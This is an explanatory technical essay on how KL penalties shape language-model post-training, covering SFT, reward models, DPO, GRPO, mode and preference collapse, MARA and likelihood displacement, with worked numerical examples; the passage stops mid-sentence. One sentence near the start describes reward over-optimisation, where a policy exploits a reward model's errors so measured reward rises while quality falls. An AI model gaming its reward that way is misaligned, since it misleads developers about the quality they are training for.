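# KL regularisation and collapse prevention when language models learn from stored preferences and online reinforcement learning

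## The training methods and the reference model

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could follow a given text. It learns to do this in pretraining, on a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues documents well but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. This post-training uses demonstrations of good answers, stored judgements about which of two answers is better, and rewards for answers that the model generates during training.

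These training methods raise the probability of some responses and, since probabilities sum to one, lower that of others. This is intended, but it can also leave a model with one phrasing or way of solving a problem where it used to have many, and it can push the model towards text that scores well but reads badly. The standard restraint is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model in training has moved from a reference copy. How much narrowing the penalty prevents depends on what it measures and on how the developer combines the training methods.

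Researchers in reinforcement learning call the model a policy and write π(y | x) for the probability it gives to the complete response y to the prompt x. The example prompt will be "Name a prime number between 20 and 30." The correct answers are 23 and 29, and 27 is a plausible wrong answer.

### Learning from a demonstration

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs a response that a person wrote or another model generated. Suppose it is "23 is prime", counted as three tokens. The loss, in the form given in *OpenRLHF* (2024), a paper on an open training library, is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the demonstration's tokens:

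L_SFT = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

If the pretrained model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the whole response has probability 0.01 and the loss is 4.61 (all logarithms here are natural). After some training, the probabilities might be 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, which raises the response's probability to 0.10 and lowers the loss to 2.30. This term does not distinguish between 29, which is just as good, and 27, which is wrong, and both lose probability unless other demonstrations support them.

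### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. A preference pair records a prompt with a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, here "23 is prime" and "27 is prime". The usual way to get a score out of such records is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

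P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two responses to a prompt have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2 it has an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so the reward scale has no natural zero.

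A reward model is a network, commonly the SFT model with a new output layer that produces a single number, which developers fit to the recorded choices by minimising

L_RM = − log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

averaged over the pairs. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Those who labelled the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The fitted reward is thus an estimate of a noisy judgement, and a policy that pursues it hard enough can end up exploiting its errors. Researchers call this over-optimisation: the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for falls.

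### The online objective and its penalty

In online reinforcement learning the policy supplies its own answers. It samples a response, something scores that response, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable. The scorer may be a reward model or an automatic check, which yields a verifiable reward: 1 for 23 or 29, 0 for anything else. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective as

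maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π

where π_ref is the reference model, usually the SFT model from which π also starts, and β sets the price of drift. They offer two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from putting everything on a single high-reward answer. The argument from accuracy applies only where the reward can be wrong, whereas the argument from variety would apply even to a perfect checker.

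KL divergence is an average log-ratio. Leave wrong answers aside and suppose that the reference outputs 23 and 29 equally often, while the trained policy outputs 23 in 90% of cases and 29 in 10%. Then

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

This is the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own samples. The forward KL averages over the reference model's samples, and here it is 0.51. The gap between the two widens as 29 becomes rarer. When the policy gives 29 only 1% of the time, the reverse KL is 0.64 and the forward KL is 1.61. As the share of 29 goes to zero, the reverse KL approaches log 2, about 0.69, while the forward KL grows without limit. A reverse KL penalty therefore stays finite even if the policy completely drops an answer that the reference model gave half the time.

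Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that minimising forward KL spreads a model over everything its target does, while minimising reverse KL allows it to settle on one part. SFT minimises forward KL, because its loss equals, up to a constant, the forward KL from the distribution of demonstrations to the policy. Lambert also warns against reading too much into this. In the experiments he reviews, models forget less of what they knew before with online reinforcement learning than with SFT, though one might expect the opposite.

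Training code estimates the reverse KL from samples because there are too many possible responses to enumerate. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of the token log-ratios. In the earlier example, "23 is prime", the reference model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. If the policy now gives them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the token log-ratios are 0.59, 0 and 0.69. Their sum is 1.28, which equals log(0.36/0.10), the log-ratio of the whole response. With β = 0.1, the penalty reduces a reward of 1 to 0.87. A sampled response with 29 in place of 23 could have a negative log-ratio and receive a small bonus, because only the expected log-ratio under the policy is guaranteed to be non-negative.

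### DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and, in its original form, with sampling during training. The penalised objective has an exact optimum, and from it Rafailov and colleagues derived a loss on the stored pairs themselves:

L_DPO = − log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the reward replaced by β times the log-ratio between policy and reference. When training begins, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios in a pair are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. As training proceeds, the update gives most weight to the pairs the policy still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

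The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Suppose the chosen response's log-ratio is −0.5 and the rejected one's is −2. With β = 0.1 the loss is 0.62, which is lower than at the start of training, although both responses are now less likely than under the reference model. The lost probability has moved to some other response, which might be 29 or nonsense, and this pair's loss is the same either way. β acts only through the log-ratios of the responses in the dataset, and the loss does not include a measured KL divergence.

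For the same reason, the reference model should resemble the model that generated the preference pairs. When the model behind a public dataset was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first trained a reference model by raising the likelihood of the chosen responses.

### GRPO, clipping and the two older copies

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is now a common choice for online training. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second large network to predict a response's expected reward. GRPO instead uses the average reward of several responses that the policy samples for the same prompt. The advantage A of each response is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a prompt asks for a prime number and four samples give 23, 29, 27 and 23, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Each correct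 response has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73, and every token in a response carries that response's advantage. If all the responses in a group are right or all are wrong, their advantages are zero and their rewards contribute nothing to the update. Because 23 was sampled twice, it is reinforced twice and 29 only once, although both answers earn the same reward.

Generating responses is expensive, and a developer may want several updates out of one batch. After the first of them, the policy is no longer the one that produced the responses. GRPO, like PPO, corrects for this with the ratio ρₜ of the current policy's probability for a token to the probability under π_old, the copy that did the sampling. It then clips the ratio:

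maximise the average of min( ρₜ A, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

over the tokens of each response and then over the group. With ε = 0.2, a token that had probability 0.5 in a good response earns nothing more once it has reached 0.6. In a bad response the downward push ends at 0.4. The DeepSeekMath run made a single update per batch, with 64 samples per question and β = 0.04. In that case π_old equals π when the update is computed, the ratio is 1, and clipping has no effect.

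π_old and π_ref are both earlier versions of the policy, but they are updated on different schedules. The iterative procedure in *DeepSeekMath* copies the policy into π_old before each batch, and into π_ref only at the start of each outer round, which spans many batches. Clipping limits the incentive to move far from π_old on a single batch, but many small updates within the clipping range can still take the policy far from where it started. Only the reference penalty pulls it back. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes the reference's role as an anchor from importance weighting, the correction that uses π_old. Replacing π_ref with a recent copy of the policy, called a reference reset, moves the anchor, so the penalty no longer counts earlier drift. A developer can also keep the clipping and remove the reference penalty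 by setting β to zero.

### Where the responses come from

The loss and the model that generates the responses are separate choices. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, classify training by s, the number of updates between synchronisations of the generating model with the model being trained. Offline training never synchronises them (s = ∞), so every response is generated before training begins. Online training synchronises them at every step (s = 1). Training with a value in between is semi-online, and they tried 5, 10 and 100.

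DPO works at any of these settings. Online, the current policy would answer the prime-number prompt several times, and the checker would mark each answer correct or incorrect. One correct and one incorrect answer, picked at random, would form a new pair. If the answers are all correct or all incorrect, the prompt is dropped from that step. Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only at s = 1, saying that its behaviour with older samples lacks a clear theory. In their DPO runs, the reference model either stayed fixed or was updated together with the generator.

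On-policy data means responses from the policy in training or from a copy close to it. Human comparisons can also be on-policy, though collecting them is slow. OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT allowed for collecting new comparisons of responses from the current best policy, then training a new reward model and a new policy, but most of the comparisons came from the supervised models.

### Measuring what goes missing

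"Collapse" has several meanings in this literature, and a training run can show one kind without another.

Diversity collapse is a large fall in the variety of complete responses to the same prompt. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, draw 16 responses per prompt and compare them by wording, by meaning (the distance between sentence embeddings) and by whether they contradict one another. These measures can give opposite results. On a story-writing task, diversity of wording rose from 0.23 in the base version of Olmo 3 to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

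Entropy collapse is a large fall in average token entropy during training. At each position, the model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the tokens in its vocabulary, and the token entropy is −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is zero when the next token is certain. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) makes explicit that token entropy is a property of the distribution at that position, not of the token drawn from it. Researchers usually average over positions in the responses used for training. In offline runs those responses come from an older model, so this average hides any fall in entropy.

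A policy that answers the prime-number prompt in 100 tokens might pick 23 or 29 with equal probability at the first token, with each choice fixing the remaining 99. Its average token entropy is only 0.007, but two samples give different answers half the time. Another policy might always start with 23 and then choose evenly between two synonyms at every later position. Its average token entropy is 0.69, about 100 times higher, even though it never mentions 29.

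Real training runs show both patterns. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that DPO cut the token entropy of a Zephyr model by only 34% while the variety of its responses collapsed. The evidence for collapse is weak, however, because the paper's rate of homogenised responses rose from 0% to at most 4%. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), entropy and variety moved together, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 across four GRPO settings for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. But that paper measured variety by counting distinct short sequences of words, which is the kind of variety token entropy should track most closely.

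Coverage collapse is a fall in the probability of the best responses to near zero while average reward still rises. Huang and colleagues measure coverage as 1/π(best responses | x), averaged over prompts, which is the expected number of samples needed to see a best response. Suppose a grader gives 1 to a correct number with a reason, 0.8 to a bare correct number and 0 to a wrong one. A policy that produces these in 10%, 30% and 60% of cases has an average reward of 0.34. If training moves the shares to 0.1%, 99% and 0.9%, average reward rises to 0.79, but the expected number of samples needed to see a best response rises from 10 to 1,000. With a right-or-wrong reward, this cannot happen on a single prompt, because average reward is then the probability of a correct answer. It can still happen across prompts, when gains on some outweigh losses on others. A policy that always answers 23 has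 perfect coverage under this definition, because either prime counts as a best response.

Verifiable tasks have a related measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If one model solves each of two problems in half its attempts, and another always solves the first problem and never the second, both have a pass@1 of 50%. At k = 16, the first model's pass@k is almost 100%, while the second's is still 50%. DeepSeek's researchers saw a similar pattern in their own model, where reinforcement learning improved the majority vote over k samples but left pass@k unchanged. They interpreted this as better selection among answers the model could already produce. Pass@k doesn't measure variety among correct answers, so the policy that always outputs 23 scores 100% at every k.

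### Why developers combine the methods

In online training with a right-or-wrong reward, a model learns nothing from a batch that contains no correct response. A model that has been trained on demonstrations is more likely to produce a correct response, and to produce it in a form that a checker can read. Stored preference pairs can be reused without new sampling or labelling, but they contain the mistakes of whichever model generated them. If the current policy used to give the wrong answer 27 and now gives the wrong answer 21, a stored pair that rejects 27 teaches it little, while fresh samples would include the new mistake.

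An experiment on a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeekMath supports this. The researchers fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, sampled either once from the SFT model or continually from the current policy. The two runs performed about equally early on, when the samples from both sources were still similar, but the continually sampled run performed clearly better later.

Claims about how these pieces interact rest on different kinds of evidence. A derivation shows what an objective favours at its optimum, which a real run may never reach. A theorem can also cover the path of training, but with simplifications. For example, Huang and colleagues prove that coverage can collapse during training, but their proof uses one prompt, exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true reward and so can see how far the measured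 reward is from it, which is seldom possible with human judgement. Training experiments change one setting at a time on an actual language model, though often on only one. Lanchantin and colleagues started every run from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model or from checkpoints trained from it. Released models show the results of full recipes, in which several things change between stages. For instance, the Olmo 3 model trained for direct answers began its SFT from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, so the diversity that Karouzos and colleagues measured in it reflects both its own data and an earlier collapse.

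## Derivations: what a KL penalty aims at

For every prompt, the penalised objective has exactly one best policy, and a few lines of algebra give its formula. We can use the formula to calculate how much variety would remain if training succeeded completely, with no error from limited data or noisy sampling.

### The optimum

Write J(π) for the penalised objective on a single prompt x: the expected reward minus β KL(π ‖ π_ref). To find the policy that maximises it, multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

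π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The normalising constant Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible responses. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

When this expression replaces the reward in J, the reference terms cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β log Z(x) is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so J is highest at π = π*. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) uses the same result outside language modelling and states that it requires Z(x), the expected rewards and the divergences to be finite.

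Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A is wrong and has reward 0, while B and C are right and have reward 1. With β = 1, the weights are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.27. Dividing them by their sum of 1.69 gives the optimal policy's probabilities, about 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. This policy scores J = 0.52. Leaving the reference model unchanged scores 0.40, and putting all the probability on B scores −0.20 because the penalty of 1.20 exceeds the reward of 1.

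A larger β moves the optimum back towards the reference model. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability of A approaches zero, and those of B and C approach 0.75 and 0.25. When β is exactly zero, every split of probability between B and C is equally good, including one that gives C none. Even a very small penalty makes the optimum divide probability between B and C in the same proportions as the reference model.

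### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since it sums over every possible response. DPO gets round this, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the steps. The Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. Both contain the same β log Z(x), because both responses answer the same prompt, so it cancels:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( β log[π*(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π*(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

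Substituting the policy being trained for π* and taking the negative logarithm gives L_DPO. In the example with β = 1, the log-ratios at the optimum are 0.48 for B and −0.52 for A. Each is lower than the response's reward by log Z = 0.52, but their difference is 1, the true reward gap. Comparing answers to two different prompts would leave two unknown constants, one log Z for each prompt.

*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DPO as containing the KL penalty implicitly. The derivation supports this only at the optimum. With finite data, a policy can fit the preference pairs without being close to π*.

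### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence for each response, and π* is the posterior. With β = 1, the evidence for B is 2.7 times the evidence for A, which turns prior odds of 1 to 2 into posterior odds of 1.36 to 1. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. The evidence for B and C is equal, so their posterior odds are the same as their prior odds.

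On this reading, training is variational inference, which searches the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents, with a sequence of steps in place of the single response.

Without the penalty, the best policy outputs only the highest-reward response, or several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward function. They regard the penalty as part of defining what the developer wants, whereas others had treated it as a correction to reward maximisation. They also separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A model's outputs may lack variety because the target is narrow or because the model approximates a broad target poorly, and these problems have different remedies.

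The KL penalty is credited with keeping the original model's fluency and diversity. Whether it does depends on the penalty coefficient β and on the rewards.

### How the target can be narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two responses at the optimum. Z(x) cancels here too:

log[ π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ] = log[ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

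If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and β does not affect the ratio. B and C stay at 3 to 1 whether β is 10 or 0.001. Lowering β therefore does not make rare correct answers more likely relative to common ones.

If the rewards differ, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities depends exponentially on the reward gap divided by β. If C's reward is raised to 1.1 and β is 0.01, the gap divided by β is 10, and C becomes e¹⁰/3, or about 7,300, times as likely as B, although B is also correct and was three times as likely to begin with. At the β of 0.04 in the DeepSeekMath run, C would be about 4 times as likely as B. The two responses tie at a β of about 0.09, and B is more likely at higher values. GX-Chen and colleagues treat 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, if two responses have equal reference probability, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward one about 10⁴³ times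 as likely as the other.

The tie point was checked on a toy vocabulary of 100 tokens. Two good tokens had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the higher-reward token was less likely under the reference policy. The formula gives a tie at β ≈ 0.13. As expected, the trained policies favoured the lower-reward token at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward token at β = 0.10.

They argue from this that common settings specify a collapsed target, so an optimiser that solves the problem correctly will produce a collapsed model, whichever algorithm it uses. The argument is strong when rewards are unequal and β is small. Reward models seldom give two good answers identical scores, and a small scoring error can then determine which answer the model keeps. The argument is weaker when rewards are equal, because the target keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers and is uneven only if those proportions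 already were. It therefore cannot explain why a model stops giving a correct answer that it used to give often.

### Is reverse KL the cause?

A common explanation for collapse is the direction of the divergence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the standard penalty as mode-seeking, meaning that it draws a policy towards one peak of the target, and they turn to other divergences. *TMPO* (2026), on diffusion models, goes further and claims that under reverse KL a policy can collapse to a single mode "without penalty". This claim is wrong because the dropped response's probability has to go to other responses, which raises their terms in the sum. That is why moving all the probability to B incurs a penalty of 1.20 times β, though with β = 0.001 this is negligible.

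Lambert's contrast between the two directions of KL holds when a model is too simple for its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues reproduced this, but when they replaced the bell curve with a distribution that could take any shape, minimising KL in either direction recovered both peaks. Language models are closer to the flexible case, but no one has shown that they can represent every π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the more defensible claim that reverse KL leads to collapse when the policy cannot represent its target, because the best compromise is then to concentrate on the outputs most likely to be valid.

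Replacing the penalty with a forward KL changes the target as well. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the new optimum:

π*_fwd(y | x) = β π_ref(y | x) / ( Λ − r(x, y) )

Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards again preserve the reference model's ratio, so B and C remain at 3 to 1. If C's reward is 1.1 and β = 0.01, solving for Λ gives a C-to-B ratio of about 32 to 1, compared with 7,300 to 1 under reverse KL. At β = 0.001, the ratios are about 330 to 1 and 10⁴³ to 1. Both targets narrow as β falls, but the reverse-KL target narrows much faster. The 2025 paper's statement that coverage depends primarily on β, rewards and reference probabilities, and not on the type of KL, is therefore too strong when rewards are unequal. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*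 (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), includes the type of regulariser among the things that define the target.

Training with a forward KL penalty is also not the same as minimising a forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for general rewards, no fixed target has a forward KL with the same gradient as the penalised objective. Minimising the forward KL from π* to the policy would mean SFT on samples from π*, which no one can draw directly. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning only on high-reward samples approximates this.

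Some evidence from physics also suggests that the direction of the KL divergence is not the only cause of mode collapse. In *Flow-based sampling for multimodal and extended-mode distributions in lattice field theory* (2021), a generative model trained on its own reweighted samples collapsed onto one of two modes under a forward KL loss, as it had under reverse KL. The paper attributes the collapse to self-training in general. Its models are small and very unlike language models, so the result is weak evidence about how forward KL performs in post-training.

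*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the opposite error. It argues that if the reference model gives every action some probability, the optimal policy does too, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The premise is true, but a policy can still collapse when the other actions have positive probabilities as small as one in 7,300. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits the algebra better. It attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising expected reward and treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. With C's reward at 1.1 and no penalty, the best policy outputs C every time.

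### Changing the rewards

If the target is the trouble, a developer can specify another one. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which makes all good responses equally likely at the optimum. The developer sets a reward threshold, and in each batch the algorithm finds z, the response above the threshold with the highest reference probability. Every other response y above the threshold then receives

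r(z) + β ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

and responses below the threshold keep their rewards. In the original example with β = 1, B is the anchor, C's reward rises from 1 to 2.10, and the optimum becomes 0.27, 0.37 and 0.37. If C had started with a reward of 1.1 and β were 0.01, its reward would fall to 1.01, and it would again tie with B. The method therefore ignores differences in quality above the threshold, and it treats a strange response that happens to satisfy the checker like any other good one.

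With a reverse KL penalty, the same change has the same effect as using a reference model that gives every good response as much probability as z. *SAGE* reshapes the reference model more directly, according to the policy's uncertainty during reasoning.

In the simplest test of MARA on a language model, Qwen2.5-3B had to produce a random integer, 1 or 2, and received a reward for either answer if the format was right. With the ordinary KL penalty, across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one run ended up giving a single answer. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers almost equally often and still learned the format. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the likelier answer under the base model, but some settled on 2. The optimum keeps the base model's ratio between the two answers, so a narrow target cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, which must have gone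 wrong during training.

In a second experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts from real chats and tested it on creative questions. The test used ten answers per question and a different reward model from the one used in training. RLOO, which appears in the table, is closely related to GRPO, and the last column gives an estimate of how many of the ten answers were distinct in substance.

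| Model | Training reward | Test reward | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA with forward KL shows the clearest gain. With reverse KL, MARA's lead over RLOO in distinct answers is 0.26, about one standard error. Semantic diversity fell in all four trained models. Ordinary training had hardly reduced the number of distinct answers, so there was little collapse to repair in this set-up.

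The last experiment used models that generate molecules, with a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations and five seeds. At one reward threshold, MARA raised the number of distinct high-reward molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. The advantage depends on how strongly the algorithm scales the reward. When that scaling was doubled, the unmodified baseline was ahead in three of four comparisons, though by margins within the noise.

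### Preference collapse and the matching regulariser

Treating good answers equally makes sense when a checker can identify them, but people prefer different answers to a request such as "suggest a drink". Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, want the policy to reproduce those differences. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, the model should choose apples 70% of the time. With Bradley–Terry rewards, the policy that does this gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the response's reward.

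The KL-regularised optimum matches people's preference proportions for every reward function only if β = 1 and the reference model is uniform. If 70% of people prefer apples to another fruit, the reward gap is 0.85. With β = 0.1 and a reference model split evenly between the two, the optimum chooses apples 99.98% of the time. A reference model that favours one option also shifts the optimum towards it. If people are split 51 to 49 and the reference model 80 to 20 in the same direction, the optimum at β = 1 is 81 to 19.

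In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the minority's choice almost disappears. This can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Replacing KL with another f-divergence, a family that includes both directions of KL, does not remove the bias. Raheja and Pochhi use the same term for a theorem about maximising reward with no penalty, but Xiao and colleagues' criticism also applies to the penalised objective.

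To find a regulariser that does match preferences, Xiao and colleagues add an unknown function R(π) to the reward and work backwards. Maximising Σ πᵢ ( rᵢ + R(πᵢ) ) over probabilities that sum to one requires

R(πᵢ) + πᵢ R′(πᵢ) = −rᵢ − λ

for every response i, where λ is a constant. At the matching policy, rᵢ equals log πᵢ plus a constant. The left side is the derivative of π R(π), so that derivative must be −log π plus a constant. Integrating gives

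R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

Neither constant affects the optimum. The remaining term is −log π, and its average is the entropy of the distribution over complete responses. This entropy bonus must have a weight of exactly one.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a KL penalty of strength β and an entropy bonus of strength η, the optimum is proportional to π_ref^(β/(β+η)) × exp( r/(β+η) ). Setting β = 0 and η = 1 recovers the matching policy. Without a KL penalty, a small η sharpens reward differences just as a small β does, so adding an entropy bonus does not always prevent a narrow target.

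Dropping the reference model creates its own problem, because nothing then holds the policy to natural language. Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with the matching regulariser and measured a perplexity of 2,344, against about 7 with the standard penalty. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, and high values usually mean unnatural text. For Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 7.15 with the matching regulariser and 5.48 with the standard penalty. They suspect the problem comes from the number of possible strings. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, almost all of them meaningless. Even if each meaningless string has a tiny probability, together they can far outweigh the sensible ones.

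Their repair keeps the entropy term for responses that count as meaningful and penalises the rest heavily. The KL divergence between the trained model and the distribution implied by the reward model was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.23 under the standard penalty, and 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, compared with 1.16. The regulariser is meant to produce that distribution, so the improvement shows that the method works as designed, but not that users get fairer answers. Xiao and colleagues sensibly restrict this aim to prompts without a single correct answer. On the prime-number prompt, a matching policy would keep giving 27 in proportion to the judges' mistakes.

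### Training that stops short of the optimum

The identity J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*) also shows that a policy falls short of the best score by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*. In the example with equal rewards and β = 0.01, the optimum gives B and C probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, but a policy that always outputs B scores only 0.003 less, on a reward of 1. Noisy samples therefore give an optimiser almost no signal to keep C, so a broad optimum does not ensure a varied model when β is small.

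The algebra also treats each prompt separately and lets the policy be any distribution over answers. Xiao and colleagues explicitly assume this, and also that training finds the global optimum. In a real network, an update for one prompt changes the answers to others.

GRPO also departs from the formula because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. For a right-or-wrong reward, this deviation is 0.5 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 0.1 when it succeeds 99% of the time. The same β weighs a fifth as much relative to the rescaled reward in the second case, so the balance between reward and penalty shifts as the policy improves.

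Developers often stop training long before it converges. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), the Bayesian reading describes what training approaches as it converges, and an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence. In one set of RLHF experiments, expected reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence throughout training, which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge their account does not explain. The formula for π* describes only the optimum, so it does not rule out a coverage collapse before training gets there.

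## Theorems: fixed preference data and fresh samples

The optimum of the penalised objective assigns a probability to every possible response, but a stored preference pair contains only two responses. DPO trains on the ratio of their probabilities. The probabilities of all other responses depend on how the network generalises and on which model generated the stored pairs. Several theorems describe when stored pairs are enough and what fresh samples add, with or without new labels.

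### What a stored pair leaves open

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and the rejected response to a prompt a probability of 0.2 each, which leaves 0.6 for all others. After some DPO training with β = 0.1, the chosen response has fallen to 0.1 and the rejected one to 0.001. Their log-ratios are −0.69 and −5.30, and the loss is

− log σ( 0.1 × (−0.69 + 5.30) ) = − log σ(0.46) = 0.489

The loss has fallen from its starting value of 0.693, but the chosen response is half as likely as before, and the total probability of all other responses outside the pair has grown from 0.6 to 0.899. A policy that gave the chosen response a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.005 would have the same loss, because it also makes the chosen response 100 times as likely as the rejected one. The loss on this pair depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it does not constrain their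 sum.

If the dataset contains a single judgement on the pair, the loss also keeps falling as the rejected response becomes rarer, and never reaches a minimum. Long training on a fixed dataset can therefore move a lot of probability to responses that no judge has compared.

### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses even as the loss decreases. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

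Their simplest experiment used prompts that contain a statement and ask for agreement or disagreement in one token. Each model had one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, then DPO on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 (the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs), and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability moved to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes". Earlier work had attributed such falls to the number of training examples and the length of the responses, but neither can explain them when there is one prompt and the answers are one token long.

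Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the geometry of the network. A language model summarises the text so far in a vector h, and each token z in the vocabulary has an output vector W_z. The inner product W_z · h is the token's logit, and the model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If W₊ and W₋ are the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens, the difference between the tokens' log-probabilities is (W₊ − W₋) · h, because the sum cancels. Training raises this difference by moving h in the direction W₊ − W₋, which changes the logit of every token z in proportion to W_z · (W₊ − W₋).

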